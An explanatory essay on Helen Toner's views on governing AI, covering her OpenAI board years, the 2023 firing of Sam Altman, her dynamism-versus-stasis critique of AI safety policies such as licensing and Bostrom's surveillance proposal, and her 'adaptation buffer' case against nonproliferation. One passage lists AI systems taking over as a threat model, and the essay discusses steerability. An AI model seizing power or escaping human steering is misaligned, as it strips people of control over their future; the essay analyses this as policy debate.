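# Helen Toner's views on governing AI since leaving OpenAI's board

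## Toner's years on OpenAI's board and the start of Rising Tide

Helen Toner is a researcher on AI policy and national security who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. She sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2023. In November 2023 she was one of four directors who fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and she left the board. Since then she has set out her views on governing AI in articles, in testimony to Congress and above all in her Substack newsletter, Rising Tide.

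Her position isn't quite what people expected. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed her for the 2025 Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Helen Toner*, felt he had to tell listeners that she was "definitely not an AI decel", slang for someone who wants AI development slowed down. Her 2023 publications give a partial record of her views as a director, which helps show whether she changed her mind after leaving OpenAI or had thought much of this all along.

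Toner studied chemical engineering at the University of Melbourne and became involved in AI in San Francisco around 2016. At Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy, according to her CSET biography. She spent most of 2018 in Beijing, studying Chinese and China's AI industry, and helped to found CSET in 2019, according to an autobiographical note reproduced in Newsletterly's *Helen Toner*. CSET made her interim executive director in September 2025 (CSET, 2025), and she now holds the post permanently.

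She told Labenz that OpenAI probably wanted her because she had several years of AI policy experience, which few people had in 2021, knew about China and national security, and had taken the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously when respectable machine-learning researchers avoided the subject. She said she entered the field for a broader reason than fear of catastrophe: big technologies remake societies for better and worse, and she thought she would probably live through one of those changes and could help it go better.

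### The nonprofit board and its Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a for-profit arm, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees held stakes in it, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole organization. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

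The Economist's *Non-profit motives*, published just after Altman's firing, explained that a majority of the directors could also add or remove board members. The board decided when the company had reached AGI, which mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology. Shareholders could not vote the directors out.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter set out what the board was there to protect. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and promised to avoid uses of AI that would harm people or "unduly concentrate power". Its most unusual promise for a company was to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that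 the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so the strength of the promise depended on the people interpreting it.

The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) noted that the principles Altman published in April 2026 contain no pledge to step aside. OpenAI has also dropped its cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm has had ordinary shares since October 2025, and the nonprofit still controls it.

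On paper, Toner was one of a handful of people who could halt the company's work on AGI. In the autumn of 2023, a journalist asked her on stage whether she would do it. She declined to say, partly because he had put the question clumsily, he recalled in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Less than two months later, the board fired Sam Altman, which gave him an answer of sorts.

### What she wrote as a director

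Toner was already arguing for binding law while she sat on OpenAI's board. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) politely disputed the claim that regulating American AI companies would hand the lead to China. They quoted several people making this claim, including Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told the Senate a month earlier that regulation carried this "peril".

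They argued that Chinese language models relied heavily on foreign research and hardware and trailed American ones by two or three years, as estimated by Chinese researchers they had spoken to. Among the Chinese models they had analysed, 17 used chips from the American firm Nvidia and three used Chinese chips. They also argued that Chinese developers already worked under much harsher rules than any US policymakers were considering. Regulations in force since January 2023 required developers to "dispel rumors" that their products generated, and draft rules from April would have required them to verify the truth of their training data.

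The first part dated quickly. By 2025 Labenz could cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as the standard example of a firm driving down the cost of frontier reasoning models. The second part holds up better, as does the general claim that carefully designed regulation need not obstruct innovation. The three wanted Congress to pass legislation making parts of two voluntary frameworks enforceable: the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. They left open which agency should have the authority, what third-party auditors should do, what companies should have to disclose and who should pay when things go wrong.

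A second text from 2023, a paper for CSET, started from the premise that AI's fast-changing capabilities pose novel and "likely significant" risks, and examined how policymakers could anticipate and manage the risks of the most advanced systems. Toner's interest in both regulation and AI risk therefore predated her bad experience on OpenAI's board.

The paper that caused the trouble was drier than both. *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner co-wrote and CSET published in October 2023, is about how governments and companies can make others believe what they say about AI. Its central idea is the costly signal: a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to follow through. Toner and her co-authors sorted these signals by when and how the price falls due:

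- A government or company can tie its own hands with a public commitment that would embarrass it to break.
- It can sink costs at the outset, for instance through licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms.
- It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification of its systems.
- It can accept reducible costs, which it pays up front and may recover over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

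In one case study, they applied this to companies. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and how the company had handled them. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Toner and her co-authors found Anthropic's signal more convincing because the delay cost it revenue, and they praised it for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had seemed to set off elsewhere.

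This shows some faith in voluntary restraint, at least when it requires a sacrifice. But a costly signal only helps outsiders decide whether to believe a promise, and doesn't let anyone enforce it. Toner wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article while she was on OpenAI's board, and nothing in it suggests that a board like that could replace law either. The best evidence that she ever put real hope in self-governance (a company restraining itself through its own board, charter or voluntary policies, without binding outside rules) is that she took the seat. By May 2024 she had publicly given up that hope.

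### The firing of Sam Altman

Altman was furious about the paper. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and in an email seen by the *New York Times* and quoted by Futurism, he complained that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". His complaint would have been reasonable at an ordinary company, but OpenAI had told its directors that their first duty was to humanity, which makes it harder to argue that a director owed the company her silence.

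What happened next is contested. Toner said on the *TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that Altman had begun lying to other directors to get her removed, as *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported. *The New Yorker* had a similar story from an unnamed source, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The board was evenly split between three directors who worked for OpenAI (Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three who did not (Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora). Without Toner, the insiders would have outnumbered the outsiders. By her account, however, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing Altman when this happened, so the paper can't have started the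 quarrel.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members, the three outside directors and Sutskever, voted to remove Altman. The only reason given in the company's announcement, which Fortune (2023) reprinted, was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company within hours.

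The two sides negotiated over the weekend without reaching an agreement. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a research division of their own. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Sutskever had apologised for his part and wanted Altman back. A day later the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him on the board. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during the crisis, which she called an "intimidation" tactic.

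Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to fire Sam Altman. It had legal control of OpenAI, but it could not stop the staff and the money from moving to Microsoft.

The directors explained almost nothing at the time, and another story spread, that people who feared an AI catastrophe had staged a coup to slow the company down. There were reasons to suspect this. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that was an early funder of research on AI risk. Sutskever told staff that the removal was needed "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Reuters reported that a letter from employees about a breakthrough called Q* had helped prompt the decision.

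Still, the people best placed to know have all denied it, and they had little reason to coordinate. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with safety practices. Shear, whom the old board had appointed, wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. Toner called the Q* report "totally false" in her interview with Labenz. She said the directors knew about that research but never received a letter about a breakthrough.

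Toner said on the *TED AI Show* that the board fired Altman because he had for years withheld facts from it, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. Each time he had an innocuous explanation, she said, and eventually the four directors stopped believing him. Her best-known example is that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. The safety explanation for the firing seems to hold up only in the sense that a board can't do its job of judging whether the company is being careful if the chief executive controls what it hears.

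OpenAI responded in March 2024 by announcing the results of a review that the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, and Altman regained his board seat. OpenAI said the firm had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust had led to the firing, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Best of AI's *Review completed, Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*. Taylor said the directors had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the turmoil, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

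The verdict was only that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal, and conduct that falls short of that can still justify it. OpenAI released only a summary, so outsiders can't tell which of Altman's statements the lawyers checked or what they concluded about them. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes Toner and McCauley's joint reply that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

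Toner has since given her account under oath, in a video deposition that California jurors watched in May 2026. The lawsuit was brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who argued that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media* (2026) reported that she repeated that the directors had learned of the launch from social media, and said she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things". The deposition doesn't independently confirm her earlier account, since both come from her, but the two match on ChatGPT. A year earlier, she had told Labenz that she chose her words about OpenAI carefully because lawyers might one day compare her statements for discrepancies.

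### The first posts on Rising Tide

By the time Toner launched Rising Tide on 1 April 2025, she was tired of the subject of OpenAI, so she started with another. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025), she went back to an old argument about when human-level AI might arrive. (She prefers that phrase to "AGI", which experts use in too many different ways.) Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought it might come within ten or twenty years and wanted to start preparing, while people with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come within thirty and thought preparing was a waste of time. Toner considers that a sensible disagreement for its time. As late as 2016, she pointed out, one writer wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036.

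By 2025 the range of forecasts had shrunk to between three and twenty years, and many of the traditional sceptics' forecasts fell within it. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which praises Toner's essay, uses Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI as its example of a forecaster with long timelines. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Toner concluded that even if the slow forecasts are right, immediate work is needed on measuring AI systems, understanding how they work internally and controlling them, along with independent verification of companies' claims and more technical expertise in government.

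A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that AI timelines had shortened mainly among people in tech circles. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether an AI might soon replace them, and they laughed. That is a fair point about how wide the consensus was, but it does less to weaken Toner's argument, which requires only that human-level AI be likely enough to prepare for. She told Labenz that she no longer thinks of herself as having short timelines, because the phrase has come to mean expecting superintelligence before 2030, and she is much less certain than that.

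Two days later Toner argued in *Rising Tide* (2025) that the core challenge of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is "steerability". She separates whether a system is "steerable at all" from the question of "steered to where", or whose values it should follow, which often takes over arguments about alignment. If developers can't reliably point a very capable system at any goal, it hardly matters which goal they would have picked. She had made a related point in 2023, when she and her *Foreign Affairs* co-authors compared the methods for controlling what chatbots say to "sledgehammers" rather than scalpels. They attributed this crudeness to how little anyone, including the developers, understood about the models' inner workings.

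## The case for dynamism over stasis in AI safety

Toner shares the main fear of the AI safety community (the researchers, advocates and funders who work chiefly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI), which is that developers will build very capable systems they can't steer. She is less keen on some of the remedies its members have favoured. She explained why in *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, published on Rising Tide on 12 May 2025. The newsletter AI Frontiers ran the same essay that day under the title *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025).

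Toner starts by defending the AI safety community, because she thinks its critics often attack it for the wrong thing. Some call it anti-technology, but the people she knows in it are nerdy early adopters and fans of the Industrial Revolution. Others accuse it of "safetyism", the urge to remove every risk regardless of the trade-offs. RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023), for example, dismisses the best-known thought experiments about runaway AI as "sci-fi speculations". Toner replies that the community, which has ties to effective altruism, loves calculating expected values and making bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. In a footnote, she tells anyone who still thinks she fired Sam Altman as part of a safetyist plot that they "haven't been keeping up".

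Toner's point is roughly that people can love gadgets and gamble with philanthropic money, yet still want very tight control over one particular technology. She found a name for this in Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), which the libertarian policy analyst Adam Thierer had recommended to her. Postrel divides people by how they feel about an open future. Dynamism is "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", and stasis is "a regulated, engineered world" that values stability and control. *Progress and Its Enemies*, a 2024 essay on the book, quotes a passage in which stasists think progress needs "a central blueprint", while dynamists see "a decentralized, evolutionary process".

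The division doesn't follow party lines. In the trade disputes of the 1990s, Postrel's dynamists were free traders, and they faced a coalition of conservatives worried about sovereignty and left-wingers worried about social justice. Toner thinks the arguments over AI safety in 2023 and 2024 followed a similar pattern. She doesn't consider AI safety inherently stasist, but says some of the AI safety community's favourite policies are, and that the community as a whole can have a stasist "vibe". She gives five examples.

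### Bostrom's urn

The example she likes least is Bostrom's 2019 philosophy paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful, or mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban the physics, but somebody would leak or rediscover it, and nobody could confiscate all the glass.

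He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world in which states can't reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no global authority can reliably settle the most dangerous conflicts between states, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He counts as devastation any event that kills at least 15 percent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

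Bostrom then argued that milder defences fall short. Censorship only delays rediscovery, controls on materials fail when the materials are everywhere, and threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. He concluded that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance could offer general protection. He pictured a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the feeds, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimated that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

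Toner quotes Bostrom's sentence about the need for "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" and says it is hard to get more stasist than that. She leaves out many of his qualifications. Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warned that surveillance could protect despots, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow alternatives. He offered "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and suggested that anyone acting on them might start with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology labs and DNA synthesis through a few monitored providers.

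Toner concedes that she can't tell how much Bostrom was exploring ideas and how much he was prescribing them. Her complaint is more about his readers. She says the idea that only top-down control can deal with a sufficiently dangerous technology "suffuses many (though certainly not all) parts" of the community. Her evidence is her own long experience, which includes commenting on Bostrom's paper, as his acknowledgements note. Others admire the paper, including the scientist Nielsen (2023), who called it "important", a view one can share without wanting a panopticon.

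### One project, one victory

Another stasist habit, in Toner's view, is assuming that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, and perhaps that one would be safest. The reasoning is plausible. If only a few projects were close to building AGI and hadn't yet worked out how to control it, they could more easily agree to wait, and a government would have fewer of them to watch. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper she cites, concluded that reducing the number of teams helps. The promise in OpenAI's Charter to step aside for a safety-minded rival seems to make the same idea company policy.

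Toner has a related worry about the "theory of victory", the end state a person is working towards, which some people in the field like to ask each other about. She doesn't object to planning backwards from a goal, but she thinks people get too attached to one outcome. Most of the theories she has heard involve a single project building AGI, whether international, American-led or run by the good lab. People usually put off deciding what that project should do with its power. She would rather have what Postrel calls "emergent, complex messiness".

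She also counts nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands, as stasist. She had criticised it in a post the month before. The post didn't mention Postrel, but Toner wrote it with Postrel's ideas "very much" in mind.

### The push for licensing in 2023

Toner's remaining example is licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) introduced the idea to much of the field in July 2023. The large group that wrote it included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and thanked Toner, among many others, for feedback.

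Anderljung and colleagues started from the problem that ordinary enforcement punishes a company after it has broken a rule, which may be too late if the harm is large. A deployment licence would work more like drug approval, requiring a developer to show that its model met specified safety standards before releasing it widely. They thought a licence for development might be needed too, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally before selling them. This licence could require good security and a risk assessment before each new training run.

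They wrote that licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could create burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also discussed lighter options, such as voluntary certification and a regulator with the power to fine. Toner acknowledges that licensing was one of several options, but she argues that the people in AI policy who focused on existential risk treated it as their standard recommendation for months. Licensing also had support in Congress, where Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put a licensing regime for advanced models into their bipartisan framework, according to Lawfare.

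Toner calls this stasist, and a licensing office does fit Postrel's complaint that stasis "asks people with new ideas to justify them to boards and commissions". But Toner had doubts about licensing before she drew on Postrel. In a footnote, she says that she co-organised two workshops in August 2023 on how licensing or something similar could work, and that the organisers concluded, "not to my surprise", that it wasn't feasible, at least at that time.

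She was on OpenAI's board then. The "not to my surprise" is hindsight, but there is a record from 2023 of what seem to be the same workshops. Toner and Fist, in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, published their conclusions that October, with a note that she held an unpaid seat on the board. CSET and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, had brought together supporters and sceptics of regulation, with staff from OpenAI and Microsoft as technical contributors. Licences for training frontier systems appeared among the ideas that would be hard to put into practice. Toner and Fist gave three reasons that applied to some or all of these ideas:

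- The industry had no mature practices for managing frontier risks, so a regulator would have had little to write into a licence.
- Government agencies didn't have enough people who understood AI.
- Heavy rules would tempt developers to build systems that fell just outside them, as people split up bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

Toner and Fist preferred to start with a registry, which they hoped would become a "seed crystal" for more regulatory capacity later. Developers of frontier models would tell a regulator how much computing power they had used, how the models performed on tests for dangerous capabilities and how they managed risk. Registration could even be a condition of selling a model legally, but the aim was to inform the government, and a developer presumably wouldn't have to persuade the regulator before starting work.

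These are practical objections, and most of them could stop applying as agencies hire people and safety practices mature. The two came closest to a dynamist objection when they warned that powerful incumbents might capture the regulator. By 2025 Toner still opposed licensing, but she had added an objection that would apply even to a competent regulator, which is that requiring central permission is a bad way to manage an uncertain technology.

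Toner may have been premature in calling the push "short-lived". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan mention recent rumours of licensing requirements for AI companies. They argue that a government serious about stopping the spread of capable models would end up needing licences, with continuing authority over what companies may release. They advise supporters of such powers to specify in advance where they would stop, and expect the demands to grow with each new model if supporters can't.

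### How AI could end dynamism

The other half of Toner's argument is less typical of a libertarian essay, because she disagrees with people who think AI risk is a pretext for control. She lists three ways superhuman AI could itself destroy a dynamic future: AI systems could take over, people could use AI to seize power and keep it, or humanity could gradually give up its ability to steer its own course.

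For this to work, Toner has to add to Postrel's idea of dynamism, because the label "dynamist" doesn't by itself imply much benefit for ordinary people. In *Defending Dynamism and Getting Stuff Done*, Postrel discussed a newspaper column that applied the label to Elon Musk, as someone whose "primary commitments are to exploration and discovery". A few such people could make discoveries at great speed while everyone else watched. Toner therefore makes human agency part of the definition. She thinks Postrel would agree, though Postrel doesn't discuss it directly. Under this definition, an economy of inventive machines wouldn't count as dynamist, however lively it was, if its human beneficiaries were dead or powerless.

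The same condition rules out some ways of preventing disaster. If people avert an AI takeover by handing enormous power to one company or government, Toner says, "we haven't succeeded". They would still have to reach a society that allows decentralised experiments and risk-taking. She suspects it would differ from today's liberal democracies as much as they differ from feudal societies.

Toner credits Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI whistleblower and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, with pressing the AI safety community on the danger of concentrated power. He was circulating a draft about it there by mid-2024. Outside that community, she singles out Jeremy Howard, who takes advanced AI seriously but considers centralised power a greater threat than a misaligned superintelligence. She says the idea of an AI-assisted "stable totalitarianism" is older, but until recently people seldom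 treated it as a reason to doubt centralised solutions.

Her essay found readers in the community she criticises. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded it for a series of readings. *Notes on dynamism, power and virtue*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes Toner at length, takes her worry further. It argues that people alive now shouldn't lock in future generations by claiming too much power, and that altruists with a grand cause may be especially prone to claiming it. This version of Toner's point is more uncomfortable because it concerns people's motives as well as their policies.

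In the essay, Toner doesn't give a way to weigh the dangers against each other. Having one AI project instead of twenty means less racing but more concentrated power. She shows that many people considered only the racing, but she doesn't say how many projects would be right, or how much extra risk of an accident she would accept to keep power dispersed.

### Postrel's five rules

When she reaches the point where readers expect solutions, Toner writes, "I don't really have them." She offers Postrel's five characteristics of dynamist rules as a place to look:

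1. They let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge.
2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many different ways.
3. They permit commitments that are credible, understandable, enduring and enforceable.
4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback.
5. They establish a framework within which people can create competing frameworks of more specific rules.

Toner thinks transparency fits dynamism well. When AI companies publish more about their models, people can act on better information, check promises more easily and make better-informed criticisms. She says the same of whistleblower protection. Third-party audits help make commitments credible, and competing auditors could form the kind of framework described in the fifth rule. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, let many people use, test and study AI without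 its developer's permission. Toner values them highly, but wants "some precautionary friction" before developers release the most advanced ones.

None of her policies matches the second rule, and the list isn't very distinctive. She calls transparency "everyone's favorite consensus recommendation". Toner and Fist had already recommended more transparency, outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers in 2023, without drawing on Postrel. She seems to have taken from Postrel's book a better explanation of preferences she already had, which is useful, rather than a new programme.

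This "friction" requires somebody to decide which open models are too advanced to release at once, how long the delay lasts and what would end it. The safeguard is voluntary if the developer decides, but if the government does, it starts to resemble the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues described. Toner calls this a narrow exception, and perhaps it can stay narrow, but it covers the models for which the argument matters most.

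Toner also suggests differential technological development, or building defensive technologies ahead of the dangerous ones, though she can't easily map it onto the five rules. The idea is Bostrom's, and he restated it in the paper she dislikes so much. She leaves out the other half of the idea, which is to slow the dangerous technologies down.

### Whether dynamism helps the dead

Toner expects AI safety people to answer that dynamism is no use "if all the humans are dead or totally disempowered", and says she doesn't disagree. But some of them press the point. If black balls exist, what does she propose instead of centralised control? Her answer has three parts:

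- If black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed anyway. (Her wording is ruder.)
- People in AI safety fixate on solutions to black balls without seeming to care how much damage those solutions would do in a world that contains none.
- There may be a few pure black balls, but there are probably also many dark grey ones, whose danger depends on how society handles them, and it would be a mistake to treat all of those as black.

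The claim that humanity is doomed is the weakest of these replies, because Bostrom denies it. He thinks a vulnerable world can survive if it builds the right institutions, and that it may have to build them before a dangerous discovery, which could leave only days or hours to respond. Someone who accepts his premises will take this reply to mean that Toner won't try to build them.

Her point about worlds without black balls is better, and Bostrom accepts its logic. He wrote that the strength of his case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. So they disagree about how bad worldwide surveillance would be and how likely a black ball is, though neither gives a probability.

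The grey balls are Toner's strongest reply to Bostrom, and they matter most for AI. Bostrom's panopticon is meant for weapons that a lone fanatic could use. In a note, he puts a race to build superintelligence in a different category, where a few powerful actors have reasons to take risks that none of them wants. A leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead. Watching ordinary citizens would do little to prevent that, as Bostrom more or less admits. Agreements between the leading developers and states might help a lot, and they need not involve a single global authority. Toner could have used this distinction to separate the parts of his argument that bear on AI from the part that horrifies her.

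A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made a different objection, that speed without direction isn't progress. People can make enduring commitments and build competing frameworks of rules only if the world stays stable long enough for those arrangements to work. Very rapid change can therefore undermine the conditions that Postrel's rules depend on. The critic would welcome faster building of housing and energy, but would not let the least cautious developers decide for everyone whether to create smarter-than-human AI. This objection applies more to Postrel than to Toner, who never praises speed for its own sake. But Toner's essay doesn't address how fast AI should advance, and a defender of dynamism probably needs a view on that.

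Neither Postrel nor Thierer seems to have replied to her in print, but Thierer would probably have found her too cautious. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. Toner wants to prepare for dangers that are not yet concrete or certain. The two could agree about licensing and still disagree about her precautionary friction.

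The closest thing to a rival proposal comes from people who share her dislike of fixed end states. Forethought's 2026 essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* introduces "viatopia", an intermediate state in which society is on track for a near-best future without anyone having to know what that future is. Forethought suggests that viatopia would include very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, open options, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. It mentions as one possible version the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals and people are free to leave. This is very close to Postrel's fifth rule.

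But Forethought also rejects fixing urgent problems one at a time. It argues that the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and that people will need some way to rank them. For example, they may have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to improve security and coordination first. Toner's dynamism can rule out some options, such as putting one project in charge of everything, but it doesn't settle that choice.

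## Adapting to dangerous AI capabilities instead of trying to stop their spread

Toner does have a proposal for one danger, misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. She set it out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025), five weeks before the dynamist essay. She disagrees with the common conclusion that the world must keep models with dangerous abilities out of most people's hands indefinitely, but she finds the premises behind it "basically right." AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, and at some point it could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon. Enough people want to do such things that some of them will try. Society isn't set up to stop them reliably, and one success could kill thousands or millions of people.

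### The plan she argues against

The version she chose to answer comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their main idea is that great powers can deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so the three want governments to limit what such groups are able to do, as they already try to with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They propose three kinds of control:

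- **Compute security** means knowing where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed put. Firmware could work out roughly where a chip is from signal delays, and disable it in the wrong country.
- **Information security** means protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) from terrorists and disloyal employees. The three don't think companies can keep out a superpower's spies without crippling themselves.
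- **AI security**, which Toner calls safeguards, means training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what goes in and out, and checking customers' identities, so that a real virologist can get answers that an anonymous account can't.

They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, because nobody can take weights back once they are public.

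Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing would work for AI developers, because good safety practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Toner and Fist made much the same argument in 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather presume developers partly liable when someone uses their systems to cause great harm. They disagree with Toner mostly about how long anyone can keep a capability scarce.

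### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Toner is open to each of the three controls as part of a broader strategy, but she objects to the goal of stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Her reason is that training the world's best model costs more every year, while matching any given level of performance costs less.

A policy can therefore target either the frontier or a fixed level of capability. The frontier moves with the most advanced models of the day, which only a few companies can afford to build. A fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid, comes within reach of more people every year. Preventing terrorist misuse means targeting a fixed level, because a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough to help with an attack.

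*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the first model able to guide a novice through an attack on the grid costs $100 million to train, and that the cost of matching it falls at that rate. Matching it would cost about $17 million after one year, $500,000 after three and $10,000 after a little over five. A rule that applied only to training runs above $100 million would soon miss new models with this capability, while a rule that covered every model with the capability would apply to more and more people.

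The same arithmetic suggests that a control that made the capability ten times more expensive for terrorists would delay them by about 15 months.

The real rate could be slower, and it may not be the same for hacking as for AI performance in general. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, roughly threefold each year, the $100 million model would still cost about $3 million after three years. But training costs are only an upper limit on what an attacker has to pay, because someone who downloads a suitable open-weight model pays nothing to train it.

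Toner compares the situation to a world in which advances in nuclear technology keep reducing the amount of uranium a bomb needs. At first, governments could watch the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become less effective as they became more invasive, so someone with Toner's dynamist sympathies would dislike them even if she took the threat seriously.

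Bernardi and colleagues had argued much of this a year earlier. They warned that controls on an absolute level of capability would reach ever smaller developers, perhaps one day individual citizens, while controls on relative capability might remain feasible. They also described the alternative more fully. They called it adaptation, meaning reducing the harm that a capability does, given how widely it has spread. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write convincing scam emails to a company's staff, the company can hide their contact details, train them to spot the emails, or limit the damage of a successful theft by keeping some false documents on its servers. Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the 2023 licensing paper, was one of the group, so at least some of the people associated with licensing never thought it would be enough.

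### The adaptation buffer

Toner thinks many open-source advocates, having shown that nonproliferation would be draconian and wouldn't work, behave as though the danger had gone away. She proposes using what she calls an adaptation buffer, the limited time society has to prepare for a dangerous capability. The buffer begins when people can clearly see the capability coming and ends when it is widely available.

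For cybersecurity, she suggests a large programme to teach critical infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face and help them change their practices. Software companies could build the best models' abilities into widely used defensive tools before attackers get equivalent models, and governments could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biosecurity, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and investing in broad-spectrum antivirals and factories that can quickly scale up vaccine production.

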